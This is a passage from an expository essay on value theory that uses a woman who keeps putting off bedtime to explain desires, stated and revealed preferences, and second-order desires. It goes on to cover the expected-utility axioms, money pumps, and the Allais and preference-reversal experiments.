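# Values, Preferences and Second-Order Desires: Why People Act Against What They Endorse

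## What are values, preferences and desires?

Value theory, broadly defined, is the study of what people care about, including what they wish they cared about. One of its oldest puzzles is why people often act against aims they sincerely hold. Philosophers, economists and psychologists all write about this using the words "desire", "preference" and "value", but they do not always mean the same things by them.

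A woman intends to be asleep by eleven because her alarm will ring at half past six and she knows how a short night feels. At a quarter to eleven she starts watching videos, and she turns off the light at one. In the morning she is tired and annoyed with herself. Kroese, Nauts and colleagues (2016) describe a similar case in *Bedtime Procrastination*, "Sarah", who stays up until two watching reruns of a series she does not even like. In their representative sample of 2,431 Dutch adults, more than half of the participants, excluding night-shift workers and people with a diagnosed sleep disorder, reported going to bed later than they would like.

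A *desire* is a state that disposes a person to bring something about. It may be weak, unwelcome or never acted on. At half past eleven the sleeper has at least two desires, to watch the next video and to get a decent night's sleep, and she still has both even though she acts on only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents a slightly more careful version of this action-based account as the most widely held one. On that version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as desiring to stutter.

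Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure, to the belief that something is good, or to a tendency to keep thinking of something in a favourable light. These accounts differ on whether Sarah wanted to watch her reruns. On the action-based account she presumably did, because she kept choosing the series. That is less likely if desire is a disposition to take pleasure in a thing, since she dislikes the series, and less likely still if desire is a belief that the thing is good. The action-based account suits this subject because it allows for people wanting what they neither enjoy nor approve of. Critics object that judging something good can also move a person to act, and that such a judgement is not a desire.

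The sleeper's choice to watch videos is weak evidence that she wanted them more than a good night's rest. On the usual definition, the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if she could not satisfy both and all else were equal. All else is rarely equal at midnight, when the sleeper is tired and the benefit of rest is hours away. The same encyclopedia entry describes someone who wants a child to do well, and who is readier to act on that desire when wide awake than when very sleepy, and when the benefit is immediate rather than a month off. It seems unlikely that the person's concern for the child changes with these conditions. More plausibly, the desire stays about as strong, but tiredness and delay make the person less likely to act on it.

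A *preference* is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that preferences are subjective. They belong to someone, so "she prefers the video to sleep" is a different claim from "the video is better than sleep". Her *revealed preference* is the ranking that an observer infers from her choices alone. By the simplest rule, an option counts as at least as good as another if she chose it when the other was available. She could have gone to bed at any time that evening but watched the video instead, so the video counts as at least as good as sleep. Her *stated preference* is the ranking she gives when asked, and at lunchtime she will rank sleep first. Her answer can be treated as a report from the only person with access to her mind, or as one more piece of behaviour, with no special authority over her choices.

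A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. At one o'clock in the morning, the sleeper may wish she did not want another video. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that the ability to form such desires is what makes someone a person. Their motives are often practical. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on desire, someone kept awake by a drunken reveller wants not to act on the urge to yell at him, mainly because he might respond by throwing rocks through the window. Similarly, the sleeper might want to lose her taste for late videos so that she feels less miserable in the morning. Or she might want this because she cares about being someone who controls how she spends her evenings, a motive that reveals much more about her.

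The remaining term is the *endorsed value*, an end or principle that a person stands by on calm reflection, whether or not she acts on it. For the sleeper, it might be her health or doing her job properly. It differs from a stated preference, which can be hasty, polite or repeated from something she read. It also differs from a second-order desire, because she can endorse health as a value without having a view about which desires she ought to have.

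### What people value and what is worth valuing

Rob Bensinger defines value theory broadly in *Ends* (2015), the introduction to *Mere Goodness*, a collection of blog posts on human value. His definition includes conventional morality and also art, food, sex, friendship and going to the cinema with a friend. It covers what people already care about and what they would care about if they were wiser and better. People use "values" in roughly the same way on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, and its *Human Values* describes its subject as "the things we care about".

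Academic philosophers mostly use the term differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), it can be a catch-all for every branch of philosophy with an evaluative side, or a near synonym for axiology, the classification of what things are good and how good they are. The entry prefers a sense that covers theoretical questions about all varieties of goodness. These questions start from everyday sentences, which in the sleeper's case might be "Rest is good," "It would have been better if she had gone to bed," "An early night is good for her," and "That is a good mattress." None of these sentences mentions what she wants. Too much cholesterol is bad for a person's health no matter how much the person likes butter, and an early night may be good for the sleeper even when she doesn't want one.

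What a person values is a descriptive question, which evidence can in principle answer, for example by observing her and asking her more than once. What is worth valuing is a normative question, and facts about her choices can't settle it without a further premise about why her choices should count. Some philosophers supply one by holding that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, so that answering the descriptive question would be the main way to answer the normative one. But few of them are willing to count every preference, and deciding which ones to exclude raises the normative question again.

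The two questions are hard to keep apart even in research that has no philosophical aims. *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) introduced the concept and defined it as failing to go to bed at the intended time while no external circumstances prevent it. This definition describes behavior relative to the person's own intention. Two years later, Kroese and Nauts gave three criteria: the person delays, has no valid reason for the delay, and will foreseeably be worse off. Some reasons are easy to judge, such as caring for a sick infant (valid) or watching a rerun (not valid). But many people stay up because the late evening is the only time they have to themselves. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) argues that psychologists should stop treating such delay as only a failure of self-control, because it can be a response to a need that went unmet during the day. Whether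 an hour to oneself is a valid reason for losing an hour of sleep is a question about what is worth staying up for, and it cannot be settled with a sleep diary.

Bensinger's own definition is partly factual and partly evaluative. "Wiser" might mean knowing more, which is a factual condition, but "better people" requires a standard for what makes people better. He acknowledges the difficulty, writing that philosophers, psychologists and politicians disagree about what people want, what they ought to want, and even what "ought" means.

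### How acting and wishing come apart

Bensinger thinks values are worth reflecting on, even though everyone already has some, because people do not always act as they wish they would. He thinks humans care about consequences, but not consistently enough to count formally as agents with utility functions (numbers assigned to outcomes that represent a consistent set of preferences). He lists several reasons people may not act as they wish, but does not build a theory on them. Their preferences can conflict, they can desire to have different desires, and they can lack the will, attention or insight to act as they would like. Research on bedtimes includes examples of nearly all of these.

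Conflict between desires is the least mysterious explanation. For *The Explanations People Give for Going to Bed Late*, Nauts, Kamphorst and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 people who often delayed their bedtimes. Some said they did so deliberately because they felt they deserved some time for themselves. If this is why the sleeper stays up, nothing has obviously gone wrong in her. She wants both rest and an hour to herself, and she can't have both that evening. Whether she has failed depends on which desire she endorses, and the mistake may have been the plan to sleep at eleven.

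She can wish for different desires on any of these nights, and also on nights when she follows her plan perfectly. She could be in bed with the light off at eleven and still resent how badly she wants the phone. Someone who tracked only her bedtime would count that night as a success, even though she still had a desire she didn't want.

Most people first explain staying up too late as a lack of will. At midnight, the sleeper judges that she ought to stop watching videos, then opens another. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. There is some evidence that it plays a part. In a 2014 survey of 177 people recruited online, Kroese and colleagues found that people with weaker self-regulation, on a combined measure, reported going to bed later than intended more often. The correlation was sizeable, at −0.52, but both measures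 relied on self-reports in the same questionnaire, and someone with a low opinion of her own discipline may mark herself down on both. A general trait also doesn't show that a lack of will kept someone up on a particular night.

Many late nights may not involve a struggle with temptation. Suh discusses a study by Kok and colleagues, who used daily diaries and activity monitors to follow college students in residence. The students went to bed later than they intended on 54% of nights. The reason they gave most often was losing track of time (32.6%), ahead of wanting time for themselves (20%). Someone who has lost track of time doesn't notice that it is midnight, so she doesn't judge that she should stop. She still wants rest, but this is what philosophers call a standing desire, one that plays no part in her mind at that moment. These reports may be somewhat unreliable, because losing track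 of time is more comfortable to admit in a diary than knowing the time and not caring.

Kroese and colleagues point out that people make bedtime decisions when fatigue, and sometimes alcohol, has made them less aware of the consequences. They therefore require only that the bad consequences be foreseeable, even if the person doesn't foresee them. Someone may know at lunchtime that five and a half hours of sleep is too little for her, but believe at midnight that it will be enough.

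If a woman often turns her light off at one in the morning, her revealed preference is the same whatever keeps her up. The cause could be a conflict between two things she cares about, a failure of will, a lapse of attention or a misjudgement about the next day, and each would call for a different remedy. A kitchen timer might be enough if she loses track of time, but it would not help if she stays up because she wants an hour to herself.

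Bensinger then adds the most troublesome gap, which is between how people *think* they wish they would act and how they actually wish they would act. The sleeper says in the morning that she should have gone to bed at eleven. She may be right about what she wishes. But eleven o'clock may also be a rule she picked up somewhere and never examined, and if she thought it through, she might keep the late hour and change something else, such as the job that starts at eight.

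There are hints of this in the bedtime studies too. Some of the people Nauts and Kamphorst interviewed called themselves procrastinators but explained that they stayed up because otherwise they could not fall asleep, which made the researchers suspect undiagnosed insomnia. These people had mistaken their behaviour for a failing. In an online survey of 145 people that Kroese and Nauts describe, 43% of those who called themselves bedtime procrastinators had no planned bedtime at all. The researchers conclude that people can procrastinate without a precise plan and without being aware of the delay at the time. Procrastinators usually have a vague, nagging sense of it, but some see only afterwards that they were putting off going to bed. That is a fair reading, though it could also be that some people feel guilty about a wish they have never settled on. With the other gaps, one could at least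 ask the sleeper what she would rather have done, but here her answer is in doubt. Philosophers sometimes appeal to the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, there seems to be no easy way to work out what those would be.

### Writing a goal down

People who only have to live with their values can leave all this vague. Bensinger is concerned with people who need a reliable and usable specification of their goals, such as those designing a safe autonomous AI, building an institution, choosing a charity or working out which virtues to cultivate. He says humanity's record with theories of value does not bode well for them. He thinks people's explicit models of what they care about are often so flimsy that their first vague impulses serve them better. In other cases a systematic approach does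 improve on impulse, and he knows of no rule that covers every case.

Suppose the sleeper could give an assistant, human or mechanical, one written instruction for managing her evenings. If she writes down her revealed preference, the assistant will queue up more videos. If she writes down her stated preference, "lights out at eleven", the instruction is precise but not quite what she wants. Sleep matters to her largely for the sake of the next day, and she could follow the instruction while lying awake in the dark. If she writes down her second-order desire, the assistant should try to make her want the videos less, which is much more intrusive. If she writes down what she endorses, she has to know what that is, and it might be her health or it might include the free hour. A donor planning a charity budget faces the same choice between last year's receipts and the principles she would defend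 to a friend. The founders of an institution face it when they decide whether to base the charter on what the members do or on what they say their purpose is.

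## What does decision theory mean by a preference?

Whichever instruction the sleeper writes down, her assistant will soon face an evening she did not foresee, perhaps because of a late train or a headache, and will have to work out how she ranks the possible results. Decision theorists study rankings of this kind. They ask what makes a person's comparisons consistent, and what an observer can do with them when they are. They usually say little about where a ranking comes from or how it feels to have one.

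A ≽ B means that a person ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ∼ B, if both hold. The options can be lotteries as well as sure things, and pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions, or axioms, on such a ranking, following the theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

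- *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She can compare every pair of options, even if only to call it a tie.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her comparisons do not run in a circle.
- *Continuity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle.
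- *Independence.* For any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides does not change which side she ranks higher.

A coin toss can illustrate independence. Suppose the sleeper prefers tea to cocoa at bedtime and must choose between two gambles. If the coin lands heads, one gamble gives her tea and the other gives her cocoa. If it lands tails, the neighbour's dog barks all night whichever gamble she chose. The dog is the same in both gambles, so she should ignore it and choose the one with tea. This rule sounds hard to deny, but in some well-known experiments many people break it and see nothing wrong with their answers.

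Some people object to continuity for a different reason. It implies that, however bad an outcome is, she would accept a small enough risk of it for a modest gain. This seems to imply that they would take some chance of dying for ten dollars. The usual answer is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small risk of being killed.

### From a ranking to numbers

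At lunchtime, the sleeper ranks three evenings A ≻ B ≻ C. She is asleep by eleven in A, by midnight in B and by one in C. Any three numbers in descending order represent this ranking, so 100, 2 and 1 work as well as 3, 2 and 1. With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such numbers exist.

Averaging numbers that only rank outcomes makes no sense. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the order the same and makes the averages 3 and 5, so the second now looks better.

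The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a way round this in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later took it up. Offer the sleeper a choice between B for certain and a lottery between A and C. If the lottery is nearly sure to give her the early night, she takes it. If it is nearly sure to keep her up until one, she takes midnight. Somewhere in between is a lottery she finds exactly as good as B, and suppose it is the one with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

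u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

On this scale, her utility falls by 0.3 from eleven to midnight and by 0.7 from midnight to one. This may not mean that she minds the second hour more than twice as much as the first, because the numbers come from her attitude to a gamble. Someone who felt the same about the two hours but hated gambling might take the gamble only if the chance of A were at least 90%, and her u(B) would then be 0.9. Several critics of the standard theory complain that it doesn't separate how people feel about outcomes from how they feel about gambling.

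The calculation also took for granted that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes that assumption unnecessary. They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ pₖu(Oₖ).

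The sum multiplies the utility of each possible outcome Oₖ by its probability pₖ and adds the results to give the lottery's expected utility. The theorem leaves only the zero and the unit of the scale open, so any u′ = au + b with a positive a works equally well. The sleeper's 1, 0.7 and 0 could become 30, 27 and 20. The gaps would still have a ratio of three to seven, but nobody could infer that an early night is one and a half times as good as a late one. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Her sister might give the same answers about the lotteries while caring far less about the outcomes.

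This procedure doesn't test whether an early night *deserves* the top rank. If the sleeper had consistently ranked one o'clock first and eleven o'clock last, u(C) would be 1 and she would maximise expected utility just as successfully. A consistent ranking can be cruel or foolish. Saying "she maximises her utility" therefore doesn't mean that she is after as much as she can get of a substance called utility. The early night has a higher utility because she prefers it. As Bradley (2014) points out in *Decision Theory*, the function describes her preferences numerically and neither explains nor justifies them.

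Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Rejecting Representationalism* and doubt that the numbers need to describe anything in her mind. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, an observer can represent her as multiplying utilities by probabilities, but it doesn't follow that she actually does this.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money and gain nothing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay ten cents for any swap she considers an improvement. She enters a shop with A, and the dealer offers her C in exchange for A and ten cents. She accepts, then trades C for B and B for A on the same terms. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

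The pump works only if the collector can weigh stamps against money and would always pay something more for the next swap, however much she has already paid. Neither assumption is obviously true. A collector who sees what the dealer is doing could also refuse the second trade without changing her mind about the stamps. Johan Gustafsson and others have revised the argument, but even a pump that works seems to show only that circular preferences cost her money when a dealer can exploit them. It would take a further argument to show that something is wrong with the comparisons themselves.

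Donald Davidson argued that if A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, it would be unclear what anyone could mean by measuring length, and that the same goes for "preferred to". John Broome similarly holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Larry Temkin disagrees. He argues that someone comparing cars might judge one pair by speed, another by safety and a third by looks, and so end up with circular preferences, and he sees no reason why she shouldn't. Broome replies that the worth of a fully described car cannot depend on which other car it is compared with. If the comparison does matter to her, it belongs in the description.

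Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer is more troubling than the stamp example, because it involves no dealer. A man has a device in his body with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may raise the setting by one and receive $10,000. Each increase makes a negligible difference to his pain, but he can never turn the device down. Every increase looks worth taking, yet he may eventually reach settings so painful that he would gladly give up all the money to go back to 0.

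The sleeper may be in a mild version of this position. A four-minute video makes no noticeable difference to how she will feel tomorrow, so each time one ends she prefers watching another to stopping. But thirty videos keep her up from eleven until one, and she prefers stopping at eleven to staying up that late. If this is what happens, she can end up awake at one without being weak-willed, just by deciding about each video separately.

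### Reading preferences off choices

So far the ranking has been something the sleeper could report. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without such reports, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". An observer would record a person's options and which one she chose, and define her preferences by those choices. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes the basic inference in its original setting, shopping. If a consumer chooses one bundle of goods when she could also have afforded another, she is taken to prefer the one she chose.

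The observer needs the choices to show some consistency, and the weak axiom of revealed preference says how much. Let C(S) be the set of options that a person is willing to choose from a menu S. Then:

if X ∈ C(S) and Y ∈ S, then for any menu T that contains X, if Y ∈ C(T), then X ∈ C(T).

In other words, if she once chose X when she could have had Y, she will not choose Y over X on another occasion unless X would have done just as well. The economist Amartya Sen proved that, given a finite set of options and a person's choices from every possible menu of them, the choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking of the options such that she always chooses a highest-ranked option on the menu. The observer can then work out that ranking from her choices alone.

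Sensible people sometimes violate the axiom. In the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. An orange she doesn't want therefore changes her choice between the apple and nothing. This makes sense to anyone who knows about table manners, but it would puzzle an observer who recorded only which fruit was in the bowl and what she took.

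Now suppose that at six in the evening the sleeper pays five pounds for software that will block videos from eleven. At eleven she finds that it does not cover her old tablet, and she watches until one. Her choices yield two rankings, sleep ≻ videos at six and videos ≻ sleep at eleven, and each is consistent on its own. The simplest rule, by which an option is at least as good as whatever she passed over for it, would instead combine the two choices and make sleep and videos each at least as good as the other. She would then be indifferent between them, and would have had no reason to pay for the software.

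The observer could try to merge them by describing the options more finely, as Broome recommends. Perhaps "videos when she is tired and they are in front of her" and "videos as a plan for later" are different options, so she has not reversed her preference. But an observer who can redraw the options after the fact can make nearly any behavior consistent, and then the axioms rule out almost nothing.

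He could also accept that she has one ranking early in the evening and another later. Decision theorists' old example of this is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A naive planner would set off unrestrained and count on sticking to the plan. A sophisticated planner treats his later choice as a fact to plan around, and has himself tied to the mast because that is the best option left. By this standard, the sleeper's planning at six was quite sophisticated, though it overlooked the tablet.

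Her choices alone do not show that the six o'clock ranking is what she *really* wants. She paid to put the videos out of reach at six, and at eleven she might well have paid another five pounds to get them back. An observer who sides with the earlier ranking is relying on something else, such as what she says about it, her annoyance in the morning, or which of the two rankings she would rather have. Meacham and Weisberg make a related complaint about deriving utilities from preferences. They argue that if every temptation strong enough to affect her choices counts towards her utility, then utility only adds up the influences on her choices and no longer captures what is of value to her.

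### Judgment or pattern of choice

Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that one option is more desirable or more worth choosing than another, and think this judgment helps explain what a person does. Daniel Hausman defends a version of this view for economics, in which a preference is a person's overall ranking, based on everything she considers relevant. The sleeper can enjoy videos more than sleep and still prefer sleep, because enjoyment is only one of the things she cares about.

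If preferences are judgments, then at eleven she either changed her mind or acted against her preference, and we can ask which. If her preference is simply whatever she chooses, she can't have acted against it. Economists who follow Hausman's reading may still assume in their models that people choose whatever they rank highest, but that assumption could be false of her.

Critics of the behavioural reading argue that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If the sleeper starts an hour-long video thinking it lasts five minutes, her choice doesn't show that she prefers an hour of video to an hour of sleep. People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose between, such as which prize they win in a lottery. Bradley argues that if a preference is only a disposition to choose, citing it cannot explain the choice, let alone justify it. He does not object to the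 weaker view that knowledge of preferences ultimately rests on observing choices.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) answers the argument from belief. Thoma concedes that economists must refer to what is in a person's mind to describe that person's options, but holds that the preference itself can remain a matter of behaviour. Presumably the economist would then record that the sleeper chose "a five-minute video" and would not draw the mistaken inference.

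Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to the complaint about explanation by arguing that a good explanation doesn't have to cite a cause. It can also explain choices by bringing many of them under a single pattern. Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, adds that behavioural preferences can even explain causally in some conditions, such as when many different states of mind would produce the same behaviour, or when the environment accounts for much of the behaviour. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, examines and rejects three strategies for rehabilitating the theory.

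The disagreement seems to be partly about what the concept is for. Francesco Guala thinks the real question is how much psychology economists should let in, and that the answer depends on what they are trying to explain. Thoma and Vredenburgh defend revealed preference chiefly as a tool of empirical economics, where it is plausible enough. Someone forecasting how many people will buy blocking software when the price falls may not care whether they buy it out of prudence, guilt or a spouse's nagging. But the motive matters to anyone who wants to know whether the sleeper stands by her purchase, and the behavioural reading leaves it out. This limits the use of revealed preference here but hardly refutes it in economics.

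### Options that resist ranking

On the behavioural reading, completeness is satisfied automatically, since a person always ends up doing one thing or another. If preferences are judgments, completeness is a demanding requirement, and Bradley denies that rationality requires it. People often have no need to compare two options, and sometimes they would be wrong to, for example when decisive information is due tomorrow.

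People can fill some gaps in their preference rankings with a little thought, and they could fill some in more than one way. Other gaps may never be filled. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A person might know everything about both and still be unable to say which she would prefer.

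Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both argued that someone in her position is not simply torn between two equally bad things. Their argument uses what philosophers call a small improvement. Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should make the legal career the better one. But the better-paid legal career, though better than the original one, is still not better than the career as a clarinettist. So the original two careers were not equal.

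Chang asks which of two drinks, a cup of coffee or a cup of tea, tastes better to the person drinking them. The drinker may find neither better, and a slightly more fragrant tea may taste better to her than the first tea but not better than the coffee. This version makes it harder to reply that one of the drinks is in fact better and she just doesn't know it, because there is little about how they taste to her that she could be missing. Raz concludes that such options are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared. Chang thinks they can be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Others, including Broome, suspect that "better" is merely vague in these cases, as "bald" is for some heads.

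Whichever of them is right, the weak axiom is hard to defend as a standard of rationality. Offered only the original legal career and the clarinet, a person could reasonably choose either. When the menu also includes the better-paid legal career, the clarinet is still a reasonable choice but the original legal career is not. The axiom requires that two options which are both acceptable on the smaller menu be either both acceptable or both unacceptable on the larger one. Bradley uses a case with this structure to argue that people can violate the axiom without any fault in their preferences.

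Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker demand, which most decision theorists accept. A person's preferences may have gaps, but they should be *coherently extendible*, meaning that it should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other requirements, especially transitivity. The musician meets this demand, because she could coherently rank the clarinet above both legal careers, below both or between them. Now take someone who has never compared tea with cocoa but has preferences about two coin tosses, each of which gives her a drink on heads. When tails means a barking dog, she would rather have tea on heads than cocoa. When tails means a quiet night, she would rather have cocoa on heads than tea. These two preferences don't form a circle, but she can't coherently fill the gap between tea and cocoa. If she ranks tea at least as high as cocoa, independence rules out her second preference,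 and if she ranks cocoa at least as high as tea, it rules out her first.

Bradley considers this the best argument for being interested in complete rankings, but not a decisive one. A person who runs into an inconsistency as she fills in the gaps could always revise one of her old judgments. If she meets Jeffrey's condition, she avoids having to do this, so meeting it is a good idea more than an obligation. The condition also suggests replacing the single utility function with a set of functions, one for each way of completing her ranking. She then counts as preferring X to Y only when every function ranks X above Y. A common rule for choosing is to avoid any option if some alternative ranks at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. This often leaves several options, and decision theorists disagree about how to choose among them.

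This gives the sleeper another possible defence. Paying five pounds showed that she was not indifferent between sleep and videos, but not that she ranked sleep higher. If an hour to herself and an hour of rest are like the clarinet and the law, then sleep minus five pounds is still not worse than videos, and she could reasonably choose it at six and the videos at eleven. But she then ends the night with videos and five pounds less, which is plainly worse than the videos she could have had for nothing. Two permissible choices have cost her money, much as three swaps cost the stamp collector, and she could have avoided the loss by remembering at eleven what she had paid for at six. The defence may not be true of her, since her annoyance the next morning suggests that, by then at least, she does rank one above the other.

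## Are people's preferences consistent, and do people know them?

Tiredness and temptation may explain why the sleeper paid to block her videos and then watched them anyway. But people who are alert and untempted also make choices that no utility function fits. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied this with gambles, because gambles consist only of prizes and probabilities, so an experimenter can work out which answers would be consistent. If Bensinger is right that humans are not consistent enough to have utility functions, these experiments should show it.

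### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. A person chooses between gambles A and B, and then between gambles C and D. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the gambles pay the following prizes in millions of francs.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
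| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Many people choose B over A because both are unlikely to win and B has the bigger prize. They also choose C over D because C is a certain million, while D carries a small risk of winning nothing.

Suppose a utility function u represents these preferences. Choosing C over D means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

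Choosing B over A means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever numbers u assigns to the prizes. Caution can't explain the choices, because u already allows for any amount of it. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without that column, the two choices are identical. Someone who answers them differently breaks the independence axiom, under which outcomes shared by both options should not affect the choice between them.

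The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the axiom, at first made the common choices himself. He then arranged the gambles in a table like this one, changed his answer and concluded that he had corrected a mistake. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants written arguments on both sides in 1974, most of those who had broken the axiom stood by their choices.

Daniel Kahneman and Tversky used smaller prizes in 1979. Of 72 people, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 99% chance of paying 2,400 or 2,500 and a 1% chance of paying nothing. In the matching pair of gambles, where both prizes were unlikely, 83% chose the 2,500. These figures may overstate how common the pattern is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding "fragile".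 It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one, as 2,400 is to 2,500. In some other conditions, the opposite pattern is likely.

How the gambles are described also matters. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that the pattern disappeared when the outcomes were split. In Allais's case, this would mean describing the certain million as, say, an 89% chance of a million and an 11% chance of a million. This could count in the axiom's favor, since people seem to obey it once they can see how it applies. But splitting an outcome on paper does not change it, so choices that depend on the layout are still inconsistent, though Savage would find this kind of inconsistency easier to excuse.

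### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 two psychologists found an inconsistency that doesn't depend on a subtle axiom. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

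On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when their prices contradicted their choices as when the two matched, so they were not simply indifferent.

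Carelessness would explain some reversals, but it should produce them in both directions. Students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the carelessness explanation formally. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that choices and prices each fail to match the true preference at some fixed rate. To produce the observed answers, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. The test assumes that errors are equally likely whichever bet the student prefers. If people find long shots harder to price, a more complicated model of error might still explain the results.

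A third experiment gave 14 students good reasons to be careful. They played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They also made every choice and named every price three times, and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third. To price a bet, the student named a figure and the experimenter spun the wheel to set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the figure, the student sold the bet at the offered price. Otherwise he played it. His figure decided only whether he sold, not how much he received, so he did best to name what the bet was really worth to him. Six of the 14 still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

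Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, in which people named buying prices for bets in 49 pairs, supports this. There were fewer reversals, as they expected, because people overprice long shots less when buying. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced it above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The sizes of the possible losses affected choices but had no such effect on prices.

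A student in the third experiment, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, though he always chose to play the safe bet. He justified the 550 by saying that he had about a one-in-three chance of winning 1,600, which ignores what he could lose. The experimenter then took him through a money pump, in which he bought the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safe bet and sold that for 401. This left him 149 points poorer with no bet to play. He laughed and saw the point. But when she suggested cutting his price for the long shot to 399, he replied that this would be "just to make myself look rational", because he would not really sell it for so little. He also wouldn't have been happier playing the long shot instead of the safe bet.

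The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", according to the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed thirteen possible explanations for the psychologists' results, including that participants might suspect psychologists of trickery. Their experiments ruled out most of them. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% priced the long shot higher when nothing was at stake, and about 70% did so when playing for money.

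The effect has held up well since. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, with losing bets as well as favourable ones. But Collins and James (2015) note that, although it was robust to Grether and Plott's changes of method, James Cox and Grether later made it less common. Cox and Grether had people price the bets in repeated auctions, where they could see the results of earlier rounds and try again.

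### Do preferences run in circles?

Economists could account for the Allais choices with a more flexible theory of how people weigh probabilities. Circular preferences would be a more serious problem, because without transitivity there is no ranking of options for numbers to represent.

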